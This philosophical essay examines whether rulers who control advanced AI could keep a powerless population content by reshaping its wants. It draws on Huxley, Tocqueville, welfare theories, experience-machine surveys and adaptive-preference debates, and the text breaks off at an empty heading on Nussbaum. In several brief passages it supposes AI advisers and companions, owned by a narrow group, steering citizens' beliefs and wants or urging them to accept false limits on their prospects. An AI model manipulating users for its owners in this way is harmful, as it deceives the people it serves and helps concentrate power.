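# Manufactured contentment: whether rulers could satisfy a powerless population by changing what it wants

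## A population that is provided for and whose wants can be shaped

Manufactured contentment is satisfaction that comes from changing what people want, or the standards by which they judge their lives, rather than from improving what they have. Political writers and novelists worried about it long before any government could reliably produce it. Advanced AI has made the worry more concrete, because it could let the same few people control both the supply of goods and the means of influence.

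Suppose that AI systems do the work and the fighting, and that a small group, "the rulers," controls those systems. The rulers might be a government, a company, or a handful of officials and executives. Everyone else lives on what the rulers supply, from food and housing to schools and entertainment. The rulers have promised to keep the population well off, but nobody outside the group can make them keep that promise.

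Rulers have rarely been free to ignore their populations. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains why. Large projects need many workers, and someone has to persuade them that the project is at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Governments also depend on taxes, and healthy, contented citizens pay more of them and rebel less. All this gives people leverage, because they can strike, vote, rebel or leave if rulers ignore them. Once machines do the work and the fighting, strikes no longer stop anything and rebels have no soldiers to win over. Elections might continue, but a government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have lost its self-interested reason to care how people fared.

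80,000 Hours accepts that people in this position might live better than today's richest do, "if the powerful chose to allow it". The nearest existing case is probably the oil state. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion piece on AI and authoritarian rule, notes that governments living on oil or minerals need few workers and can afford both a strong police force and bribes to keep the public complacent. The piece offers some hope that citizens will keep influence as consumers, through boycotts. But boycotts would not work in the full scenario, in which people spend only what the rulers have given them.

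80,000 Hours calls extreme concentration of power far from guaranteed, since AI abilities might level off, regulators might spread the gains, or would-be rulers might not trust their own AI systems enough to rely on them. But one can ask how people would fare under such rulers without first settling how likely they are.

The rulers in the scenario also own the systems that people consult, learn from and talk to. In a fictional 80,000 Hours story set from 2029 to 2035, citizens ask their personal AI advisers about a merger of two AI companies. The advisers run on those companies' models and argue that the merger is good for the country. This influences what citizens believe, and media, companions and schools under the same control could also shape what people want.

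### Two ways to close a gap

A person is dissatisfied when she wants more than she has. Rulers who have promised to satisfy her can give her the goods, services, care or freedoms she already wants, which is provision. Or they can change her wants, so that she wants only what they already supply or something else they can supply easily. This is a form of preference shaping, the influence, deliberate or incidental, of a more powerful party on what people want. The Stoics recommended something similar as a private discipline, and many people have found it good advice, but a Stoic works on his own desires and can stop when he chooses.

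For example, a person might have ten wants of equal weight. Four cost the rulers little to satisfy: food, a warm flat, medical care and music. The other six are to study, to travel, to do work that others depend on, to read an uncensored press, to bring up her children as she thinks best, and to live in a house by the sea.

Under provision, the rulers meet nine of her ten wants. She still wants the house on the coast, but there is not enough coast for everybody. Under want reduction, the rulers supply only the first four things, and years of schooling and AI companionship rid her of the other six wants, so all four that remain are met. Under want replacement, she loses the same six but acquires six cheap ones, perhaps for the next episode of a serial or a higher rank in a game. The rulers meet those too, so she again has ten wants, and all of them are met.

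| Case | Share of current wants met | Wants met | Wants unmet | Original wants met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 90% | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Want reduction | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Want replacement | 100% | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The ranking of the three cases depends on the column. Provision comes last on both the share of wants met and the number unmet, with the other two tied. On the number met, replacement leads, provision is one behind and reduction is far behind. On the wants she started with, provision leads by nine to four. The example simplifies heavily by treating each want as either met or unmet, and by giving a want for a serial the same weight as a want to bring up one's children. Anyone who rejects equal weighting already has a view about what makes a life go well.

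### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers commonly sort such views into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Pleasure includes quiet enjoyment as well as bodily pleasure. Under this theory, goods, freedoms and other people affect a person's welfare only by affecting how she feels, and an unmet want is bad for her only to the extent that it hurts or keeps her from enjoying something.

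According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's wants are satisfied. A want is satisfied, in this sense, when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not she feels anything about it. A woman who wants a faithful husband and wrongly believes she has one feels content, but her want is not satisfied. Desire theorists disagree about which wants count, and some include only those a person would have if she were well informed.

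According to objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The usual examples are knowledge and friendship, and often achievement and freedom. The list may also include pleasure, so someone who accepts the theory can grant that contentment has some value. The persistent difficulty is explaining who decides what belongs on the list, and on what authority.

### From mild despotism to the World State

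Alexis de Tocqueville, the French political writer, described a contented and powerless people in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared that a nation of equals, each absorbed in private comforts, would come under a mild despotism in which a vast guardian power looked after their needs and pleasures, managed their main affairs and kept them in permanent childhood. It would bend their wills without breaking them. However, Tocqueville's citizens still elect their guardians, and they become dependent through their own habits, not because anyone engineers what they want.

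In *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932), rulers shape what people want. Huxley was not quite the first to imagine this. Yevgeny Zamyatin's earlier Russian novel *We* closely resembles *Brave New World*, though Huxley denied having read it. *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (Farrell, 2023) traces much of what the two novels share to H. G. Wells. But Huxley described in unusual detail how wants could be manufactured.

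The story opens in London in the year 632 "After Ford". Ten World Controllers govern two billion people. Nobody in civilised territory gives birth. Instead, technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes, from Alphas at the top to Epsilons at the bottom. They can make up to ninety-six identical twins from one lower-caste egg.

The shaping begins while the embryos are still in their bottles. Those bound for work in the tropics pass through alternating warm and cool tunnels, and the staff give them hard X-rays in the cool ones so that they develop a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers, who will have to make repairs in mid-air, get a double flow of nourishment whenever they are upside down, and grow up truly happy only when standing on their heads. The lower castes get less oxygen, which stunts the brain first. The Director of the hatchery tells his students that the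 secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

After birth the methods become psychological. Nurses let eight-month-old Delta babies crawl towards picture books and bowls of roses, then set off sirens and electrify the floor. Two hundred repetitions leave a lifelong hatred of books and flowers. The planners want Deltas to hate books because reading might undo some of their other conditioning. The hatred of flowers reverses an earlier policy, which taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would use transport to get there. They did, but they consumed nothing else, because landscapes are free. So the planners replaced the love of nature with a love of country sports that need elaborate equipment.

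That is want replacement, but unlike in the ten-wants example, the new wants cost more to satisfy than the old ones. The World State raises demand to keep its factories busy. Rulers who wanted to provide for a population cheaply could use the same technique to lower demand.

Sleep-teaching, a recorded whisper played under the pillow, instills the subtler attitudes. Early experimenters failed to teach facts this way. One boy could recite a sentence about the length of the Nile but could not say which river in Africa was the longest. Attitudes were easy to instill because the child did not have to understand anything. Beta children hear 120 times a session, three sessions a week for thirty months, how glad they are to be Betas, who need not work as hard as Alphas and are not stupid like Gammas. The Director boasts that such suggestions eventually make up the adult mind that "judges and desires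 and decides".

Huxley's state shortens the time adults wait for what they want, on the theory that strong feeling builds up during the wait. The longest wait one student can remember is nearly four weeks, for a girl he wanted. The state entertains people with "feelies", films with touch and scent. Georgetown Security Studies Review compares them to today's short AI-generated clips, which also give pleasure while requiring little effort from viewers. The comparison is partly fair, but the feelies are a minor part of how the state controls people, and viewers who had not been conditioned in its nurseries might tire of them, as one visitor to London does.

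The drug soma relieves whatever discontent remains. Workers collect four half-gramme tablets after a shift and six on Saturdays. Lenina, a well-adjusted young woman, comes to want one particular man, which her society discourages, and she takes three tablets on the evening he leaves her at her door. A few people are still dissatisfied, and the Controllers send them to islands. Huxley thus gave his rulers near-perfect techniques for shaping wants, but showed them failing with some people. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "desired dystopia" to mean a lasting world of little value that most people in it want. The World State fits the term for readers who think it holds little of value despite its happy citizens.

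### Mond's defence

John, "the Savage", is the man who leaves Lenina at her door. He grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. After he throws the workers' soma out of a window, he comes before Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe. Mond's defence takes up most of the sixteenth chapter of BCcampus' *Brave New World* (2014), an open textbook edition with notes.

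Mond's central claim is that people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". He admits that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but says that nobody can write tragedies in a stable society and that free science would upset the stability. He was once a good physicist but gave up science to become a Controller. Earlier in the novel, he bans a brilliant biology paper because it might lead clever readers to think that life had some purpose beyond well-being, though he reflects that they would quite possibly be right.

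When John expresses disgust, Mond replies that contentment always looks squalid beside the drama of misery, which is a reasonable point about how it appears to spectators. He adds that the lower castes, who make up eight-ninths of the population, are happier than the people above them. Epsilon work is no sacrifice for an Epsilon, because he wants nothing else.

In the BCcampus text, Mond also cites two experiments. The Controllers cleared Cyprus and settled it with 22,000 Alphas, who had to run everything themselves. Those with dull jobs schemed to get better ones, and within six years there was a civil war. When 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland, the Controllers cut the working day to four hours, which led to unrest and a large rise in soma use. The government therefore leaves thousands of labour-saving inventions unused and keeps a third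 of the population working the land, though it could synthesise all its food.

Huxley invented both experiments, and they would be weak evidence even if they had happened. The Cyprus settlers had been conditioned for Alpha work, so their failure doesn't show how unconditioned people would share out the drudgery. The Irish had been taught from infancy to hate solitude and, in the lower castes at least, books. Mond justifies the regime by pointing to their empty free time, but the regime's own conditioning had made it empty. The Irish case is relevant to the AI scenario in one respect. Mond can fill people's days with seven and a half hours of easy labour, while rulers whose machines did everything would have to invent such work or find another way to occupy people.

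In the next chapter of Huxley's novel, John asks whether a man in an armchair, with a girl beside him and a feely to watch, has not been degraded by his pleasures. Mond asks what position the man has been degraded from. He says the man is perfect as a happy citizen and may be degraded by some other standard, but one has to stick to a single set of postulates. John answers with a line from *Troilus and Cressida*, that value "dwells not in particular will", meaning that a thing must be precious in itself as well as to the person who prizes it. John's view is close to objective-list theory, while Mond draws on hedonism when he talks of agreeable sensations and on desire theory when he says that people get what they want. Mond does not have to choose between these two theories because they rarely give different answers for a population like his.

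John ends by saying that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy", and adds the right to have cancer, typhoid and too little to eat. John claims them all. He concedes too much, because poetry and freedom don't require disease or hunger. Mond offers medicine together with conditioning, or neither, and John chooses neither without asking whether the two can be separated. No character in the scene argues for providing people with medicine while leaving them free. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley himself said the story's most serious defect was that John had only two alternatives, both of them bad.

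### Huxley's later forecasts

Huxley also made the idea a serious prediction. In October 1949 he wrote to George Orwell, who had sent him *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a novel about a regime that rules by surveillance, torture and fear. In the letter, reprinted by Letters of Note, Huxley praised the book but doubted that rule by "the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely, because he thought it arduous and wasteful. He expected rulers to discover within a generation that infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs governed people more efficiently than clubs and prisons, and that they could satisfy their lust for power just as fully by "suggesting people into loving their servitude".

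Huxley had already made this argument in *Brave New World*. Mond tells students that the state first tried to force everybody to consume. It machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green and gassed two thousand lovers of culture at the British Museum before the Controllers saw that force was no good and turned to slower and surer methods. The letter added a date and a technique, and Huxley was wrong about both. No government came to rule by drugged hypnosis in the generation after 1949, and none gave up its prisons. His more general claim, that rulers will move from coercion to suggestion when suggestion takes less effort, does not depend on that technique.

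Huxley had grown gloomier by the time he published *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), a set of essays on how far the world had caught up with the novel. In 1931 he had thought there was plenty of time, but now he believed the nightmare he had set in the seventh century After Ford was "just around the next corner". In a passage excerpted by ReadingGroupGuides, he judged that, barring nuclear war, something like his own dystopia was more likely than something like Orwell's. He based this on recent research on animal and human behaviour. Punishment stops unwanted behaviour only for a time, he wrote, whereas rewarding desired behaviour is more effective in the long run. He concluded that terror works less well on the whole than non-violent manipulation of people's surroundings, thoughts and feelings.

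That conclusion confuses giving people what they already want with changing what they want. A rat that presses a lever for food wanted food before the experiment began, and the experimenter controls it by supplying that food. Rulers who govern by reward in this sense provide for people on certain conditions. The nurses with the roses and the sirens decide what the child will want in the first place, and the superiority of reward over punishment is no evidence that rulers could do that to a whole population.

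## The view that contentment is enough

Suppose rulers could shape what a whole population wants, and the people were then content every day for the rest of their lives. On one view, these people would be doing well. Having their contentment engineered would not affect their welfare, unless the engineering had side effects that made them worse off later. Hedonism and desire theory can both lead to this view.

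### The hedonist argument

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham began his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by writing that mankind is governed by "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". This opening contains a claim about what motivates people and a claim about what matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but only the second bears on welfare.

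Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, observes that many people think an event has to affect someone's experience before it can benefit or harm her. If a stranger insults a woman behind her back and she never feels any effect of it, it is hard to say what she has lost. Hedonism is attractive because it goes only a little further, claiming that pleasure and pain are all that count. On this view the cause of contentment doesn't matter, so two people who feel exactly the same all their lives are equally well off, even if one is content because she has good friends and the other because she has been conditioned to be.

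Everyday judgements give this view some support. Nobody chooses her own temperament or her first wants. They come from genes, parents and schools, and people don't discount a cheerful woman's happiness because she inherited her temperament. If medication lifts someone's depression, she is better off, even if she didn't reason her way out of it. A critic can answer that the doctor was trying to help her, while rulers are looking after themselves. But a hedonist will doubt that the motive makes any difference to the patient's own life if she feels the same either way.

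Hedonism has nevertheless had few defenders among recent philosophers. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, attributes its decline to two objections. One is that it is a "philosophy of swine", which reduces everything valuable to a single common denominator. The other is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions. Before answering them, Crisp asks what enjoyment is. He defends the older and less fashionable theory that enjoyable experiences share a distinctive feeling tone. The rival theory is that an experience is enjoyable because the person takes some attitude to it, such as wanting it. If enjoyment consists in wanting the experience one is having, rulers can do a woman good just by changing what she wants, whereas on Crisp's theory they must also change how her days feel.

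### Counting the wants people actually have

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, counts a person's actual wants and rejects the restriction to well-informed wants that some desire theorists favour. On this theory, a person's welfare is the total strength of her satisfied wants minus the total strength of her unmet ones, counting only what she wants for its own sake. She must still want the thing when she gets it, so someone who wants fame today but no longer cares about it when she gets it tomorrow gains nothing.

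The standard objection to the theory is that people often want things that are bad for them, such as a drink from a river they don't know is polluted. Heathwood replies that quenching one's thirst is good in itself, but that the theory still counts the drink as a mistake because the illness that follows frustrates far more wants than the drink satisfied.

Heathwood treats advertising the same way. Suppose late-night infomercials make a man want a vacuum-powered haircutting device. He will probably have lost interest by the time it arrives, in which case it does him no good, or he may have spent money he needed for something else. But if he is glad to have it and stays glad, Heathwood says he is better off, since an objectionable origin does not by itself make a want defective.

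That reply extends to brainwashing. Heathwood thinks it makes sense to say that a brainwashed person doesn't "really" want something only if the implanted want conflicts with many of her others, so that satisfying it frustrates them. His theory already counts that frustration as bad for her. But this test is awkward when applied to AI rulers. Clumsy conditioning harms a person by leaving her wants in conflict, while thorough conditioning also removes the conflicting wants, so the test treats her new wants as more authentic the more completely the rulers remake her.

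Heathwood also asks whether low tastes make people worse off. A man who likes piped background music may be worse off than a twin who likes Mozart, because he will get bored with it sooner or never want it as intensely. If both want and enjoy their music equally, Heathwood sees no reason to rank the twin higher. He adds in a footnote that people who will never be able to afford concerts or fine dinners are probably better off with cheap tastes. This is a good argument for reducing people's wants when the scarcity is real, but rulers who decide what people can afford can create the scarcity that the argument depends on.

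John Rawls, the American political philosopher, imagined a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. Heathwood's last reply is that this man is doing well if he gets to count them, but that a life can be high in welfare and low in achievement, dignity or virtue. On this view, people who recoil from the grass-counter's life are noticing that it is poor in those other respects.

*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) goes further and argues that the best version of hedonism and the best version of desire theory are the same theory, because pleasure just is the subjective satisfaction of desire. If so, Huxley's Controller was right not to choose between them. In the 2005 paper, though, Heathwood says the simple desire theory is probably false, because it counts as good for a person the satisfaction of wants about remote matters that never touch that person's life.

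### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick, an American philosopher, introduced the experience machine in 1974 and refined it in *The Examined Life* (1989). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces the later version. The machine can give a person any experience she wants, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back, and the experience feels exactly like the real thing. She can programme the rest of her life using a library of suggestions, and include some randomness if she likes. Once plugged in, she forgets that she did so. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone who wants one, so she need not stay out to help others. Nozick asks whether she would plug in for life, rather than for two years at a time as in the 1974 version.

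Bramble reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism implies that it would be. It follows that hedonism is false. Nozick wrote that contact with reality matters whether or not anybody desires it, and he used the question about plugging in to help readers see this. He did not infer the first premise from what people would choose.

Someone in the machine keeps her old wants and falsely believes that the world satisfies them. Rulers who manufacture contentment by replacing wants need not deceive anyone, because they really do supply what people now want, such as the next episode of the serial. So the machine is a problem for hedonism, but a desire theorist can say that a woman who wants real friends doesn't get them in the machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same theorist must also say that the minority who want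 to plug in would be better off doing so.

### Would people plug in, or unplug?

For decades philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested this on first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario (84%) chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

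Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then offered them a free swap, which only about 10% accepted.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, looked for this bias by reversing the question. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they wanted to be unplugged. About 24 students answered each version of the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they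 were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, which stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay plugged in.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong preference for reality, but they don't show that status quo bias explains everything. If that bias alone explained Weijers's 84%, only about 16% should have left the machine when De Brigard didn't describe the life outside it, but 54% did. The comparison is rough, because the two men tested different students and De Brigard never gave his own students Nozick's original scenario. Reversing the question also doesn't remove the bias, but makes it favor the machine. De Brigard still holds his view, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion as a second explanation.

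Weijers tried to remove the bias. He asked his students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now settle permanently in one, and the students had to say which was best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine.

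In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) breaks that gap of about 40 points into three steps. Cutting irrelevant details from Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, having people choose for a stranger accounts for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality accounts for another 12. Only the last step deals purely with the status quo, though advising a stranger probably also loosens people's attachment to their own lives. On these figures, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 points, a good deal of the reluctance but well short of all of it.

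Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. Basil Smith, another philosopher who ran such surveys, argued that people want to keep particular people and places, which is sensible. Weijers's later surveys give this some support. Among 140 American online workers, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a private machine. In a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends were already in machines of their own, 68% said they should. An earlier set of slides, Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), tentatively suggests that the status quo effect is about 25%, and that most or all of it may come from wanting to keep relationships.

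Boris's machine life was also much more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that people could value reality and still advise him to give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 online participants, 73 chose reality for him. Participants could not call the two lives equal, but only one of the 73 said, when explaining the choice, that it made no difference.

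The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a better objection. In Rowland's version, people can choose reality without losing any pleasure, so anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that reality matters should choose it. His result shows that most people give reality some weight, whereas a hedonist must give it none. Weijers's result shows that many people would give reality up for a more pleasant life.

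Bramble reports that Crisp uses evolution to explain any remaining belief that honesty and real accomplishment are good in themselves. Early humans who valued these things would have avoided deception, hunted better and won status, so evolution could have produced the belief even if it is false. Bramble asks how a useful desire turns into a belief about what is good for people generally, and which beliefs about welfare would survive the same argument. The second question is a serious one for Crisp, because believing that pain is bad is also obviously useful for survival, so the same argument could cast doubt on that belief.

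### Wants that fit the circumstances

Manufactured contentment would give people wants that fit what is available to them. When poverty or oppression produces such wants, philosophers call them adaptive preferences and already distrust them. Critics such as Martha Nussbaum hold that satisfying a want deformed by deprivation does a person no good. Several philosophers have defended people with adaptive preferences, for quite different reasons.

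Harriet Baber argues that most supposed examples of people adapting their desires to bad circumstances are mistaken. A woman who stays in an exhausting, badly paid job because the alternative is no job still wants a better one. Desire theory can explain why she is badly off, because she isn't living the life she would prefer if it were open to her. Baber adds that when a poor person really has acquired a taste for something outsiders think bad, satisfying it usually still leaves her better off than frustrating it would. This argument defends desire theory against its critics, but it also implies that rulers can't assume a quiet population is content, since it may still have all its old wants.

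In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many wants people form to fit their options are fully rational and worth pursuing. For example, someone might give up on being a concert pianist and grow to love teaching. Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal of a want to tell the good cases from the bad ones. This works well for the piano teacher, whose judgment nobody has tampered with, but less well when rulers shape the standards people use in the appraisal.

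Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, objects to how outsiders apply the idea of adaptation to real people. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* describes growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. Many refuse cures. Non-disabled people find this so surprising that researchers have named it the "disability paradox", and one easy explanation is that disabled people have merely adapted to a tragedy. Barnes replies that such diagnoses "can simply entrench pre-existing biases" when they are misapplied. An outsider who assumes that a disabled person's life is bad will treat every report that it is good as further proof of damage, so nothing she could say would count in her favour.

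This is a strong warning against overruling contented people, including those living under AI rulers. But their situation differs from that of the people Barnes defends, many of whom campaign and march in Disability Pride parades. Those campaigners are satisfied with their bodies but not with how others treat them, and nobody designed their contentment to save money. Begon thinks that taking satisfaction at face value could hide oppression, because nobody would complain of it. She also points out that someone can judge her own well-being reliably without being a reliable judge of what justice entitles her to. A defender of contentment can accept that, since the defender's claim is only about how well people are doing.

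Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, makes the most general argument. Many theories of morality, justice and the personal good give an important role to people's preferences. Adaptive preferences look like exceptions that these theories can't handle, so philosophers have treated adaptation as a reason to revise the theories. Dorsey argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling.

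Two comparisons help to show why someone might think so:

1. A man who can't afford to travel takes up gardening and comes to prefer it. His want is adaptive and there is nothing wrong with it, so adaptation is not enough to make a want defective.
2. Two women each want to stay with a violent husband. One has no money to leave and has grown used to him. The other is rich and free to go, but has always thought violence romantic. If the first woman's want is a bad guide to her welfare, so is the second's, and the second woman has adapted to nothing.

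In the second comparison, the trouble seems to lie in the violence or in how the women think about it, and their adaptation is at most a sign of that trouble. This removes one objection to manufactured contentment, but a critic can agree with Dorsey and still object to the content of the new wants or to the rulers' manipulation. Besides, an infant in whom rulers install a want has not adapted to anything.

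### Scoring the ten wants

These positions give different results for the woman with ten wants. Under provision, nine of the ten were met. Under want reduction she had four wants, and under want replacement she had ten, and in both cases all of them were met. Heathwood's sum is the easiest to apply.

| Way of counting | Provision | Want reduction | Want replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathwood's sum, all wants equally strong | 8 | 4 | 10 |
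| The same sum, with the six new wants half as strong | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| The same sum, if her six old wants secretly survive, as Baber would suspect | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Hedonism, if each met want gives one unit of pleasure and unmet wants never trouble her | 9 | 4 | 10 |

Replacement scores highest on the first line, and reduction scores poorly because removing a want only ends the frustration. But replacement's lead is fragile because it depends on the example's equal weights. Replacement beats provision only if the new wants are more than two-thirds as strong as the old ones.

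The change itself also loses points. In any year when the rulers have stopped meeting her six old wants but she still has them, she scores −2, ten points below provision. Replacement at full strength then scores two points a year more than provision, so each such year takes five years to make up. Rulers who started with newborn children would avoid that loss.

The hedonist's verdict assumes something about the woman's feelings that the example doesn't state. If she were equally cheerful in all three cases, a hedonist would judge her equally well off in each. Baber's verdict assumes that the rulers have only suppressed her old wants. If they had erased those wants, and she would turn down study or travel if offered them, Baber would have no obvious reason to judge her worse off.

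The other three give no number. Bruckner would count the woman's new wants if she endorses them on reflection. Barnes would object to an outsider who lowered her score just because he would hate to live that way, but Barnes's argument about disability doesn't require giving replacement the highest score. Dorsey would not count it against the new wants that they fit what was available, though he could still rank provision first for some other reason.

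### An implant that makes any treatment acceptable

The hardest case for this view is an implant, or a drug without side effects, that makes a person accept whatever anyone does to her. The rulers could keep her in a cell, work her sixteen hours a day and beat her, and she would sincerely say that she wanted nothing different. If contentment is enough, the rulers would have kept their promise of welfare.

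A hedonist's judgment depends on what the implant does. If the beatings still hurt and she has merely stopped objecting, she is doing badly, however willing she is. This follows directly from Crisp's feeling-tone theory. So a hedonist can condemn a device that produces only acceptance, but this objection would not apply to one that replaced the pain with enjoyment.

Desire theorists can make a similar distinction. Derek Parfit imagined someone who offers to addict you to a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection and always get it at once. A theory that adds up satisfied wants seems to imply that you should accept. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?*, now holds that a want counts only if the person is genuinely attracted to the thing, not merely disposed to pursue it. On this view, an implant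 that produced only obedience, or a craving for something that held no appeal, would not improve a person's welfare.

The remaining case is a device that works perfectly, so that the prisoner loves her days and feels no pain. Surveys suggest how people might react to it. Hindriks and Douven (2018) offered participants either an experience machine or an experience pill, which changes how a person feels without hiding the world from her. The machine was accepted by 29% and the pill by 53%. Another survey, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked people at a Chinese university about a world where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high. Only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want to bring about. The questions differ too much to compare the results directly. The second also asks about the value of a whole world, which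 people may judge differently from the welfare of those living in it.

Heathwood's 2005 paper does not discuss an implant, but his replies about other repellent lives apply here too. He would tell readers not to imagine themselves in the cell with their present wants, since the prisoner doesn't have them. He would agree that her life is degrading and that she achieves nothing, but he would deny that her being well off gives other people a reason to put her there. On his account, what is good for someone gives that person a reason to act. Other people's reasons depend on whether the whole state of affairs is good, and that may depend on where the welfare comes from.

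So a defender of this view can condemn the rulers as harshly as anyone and still hold that the prisoner is doing well. The view is harder to defend if the rulers offer the choice in advance to a woman who is still free. She can choose provision, which scores 8, or the cell and the implant with ten new wants as strong as her old ones, which scores 10. On Heathwood's theory, she has a self-interested reason to choose the cell. She may have other reasons to refuse, such as her dignity or the work she hoped to do, but on this theory she would sacrifice some of her welfare by acting on them.

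## The view that wants formed by rulers do not measure welfare

Many philosophers would take Heathwood's verdict on the cell and the implant as a sign that his theory measures the wrong thing. If rulers can set what a woman wants, they argue, getting what she wants no longer shows how well she is doing. Her contentment may be pleasant, and some of it may be good for her, but the rulers can't offer it as proof that they have kept their promise. But nobody invents her own wants, so defenders of this view have to explain which wants don't measure welfare when satisfied, and why.

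### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the fable famous among philosophers with *Sour Grapes* (1983). A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is sure he will never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster called wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences.

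Elster defines adaptive preferences narrowly, as Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development*. He distinguishes adaptation from learning, which people rarely reverse. Someone who prefers the city while living there, and the country after moving, has only adapted. He also excludes deliberate self-shaping, as when a Stoic sets out to want less, and manipulation, in which one person deliberately changes what another wants. He distrusts adaptive preferences because they form by a process that the person neither controls nor notices.

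By these definitions, manufactured contentment is mostly not adaptive preference. The fox in the fable talked himself out of wanting the grapes. Elster knew that resignation usually suits rulers, but he held that in a true case of sour grapes, people resign themselves because it spares them frustration. Rulers who used AI companions to produce the same resignation would be manipulating people. Still, his question about justice applies more strongly to such rulers than to the fable, because they would control both what people get and what people want.

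Breakey argues in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that the fable of the fox and the grapes has made adaptation seem worse than it is. The fox wrongly comes to believe that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He could simply have stopped wanting them, which Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. Giving up a hopeless want spares a person disappointment, anxiety about the outcome, the discomfort of craving, and conflict with her other wants. Breakey's defence assumes that she has no reason to expect things to improve. If her AI companion advises her to accept that she will never study, while its owners could open a university tomorrow, she may be adapting to a false picture of her prospects.

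### Sen's deprived person

The Indian economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who, unlike Elster's fox, may never have wanted much. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen doesn't believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy. He accepts that happiness is valuable, but thinks other things are valuable too.

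Sen gives a different argument against measuring welfare by desire. People with no hope "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people want as a matter of course, so how strongly people desire something depends partly on their circumstances. He mentions the battered slave and the tamed housewife, whose few desires may all be satisfied. He allows that a desire is often evidence of what someone values, but this evidence is least reliable for the people whose welfare most needs checking.

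Sen's best-known example is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6% of widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group in health and nutrition. The gap is large, but the survey covered health, not wants. The widows may have judged themselves by a lower standard, or felt ill and not thought it worth saying.

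Sen would instead measure what people can do and be. Suppose one poor man is richer than another and buys more food, but is worse nourished because he has a parasitic disease. He has the lower standard of living even though he is richer. Sen calls the conditions a person achieves, such as being well nourished, "functionings", and the person's ability to achieve them "capabilities".

This view deals easily with rulers who starve people and train them not to mind. Its implications are less clear for the woman with ten wants, whom the rulers feed, house and nurse under all three policies. Sen's conditioned man is also poor and ill, which gives the example much of its force. A critic who says that a healthy, comfortable woman is deprived needs a list of the capabilities that matter, and Sen has never been willing to endorse one.

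### Nussbaum's list

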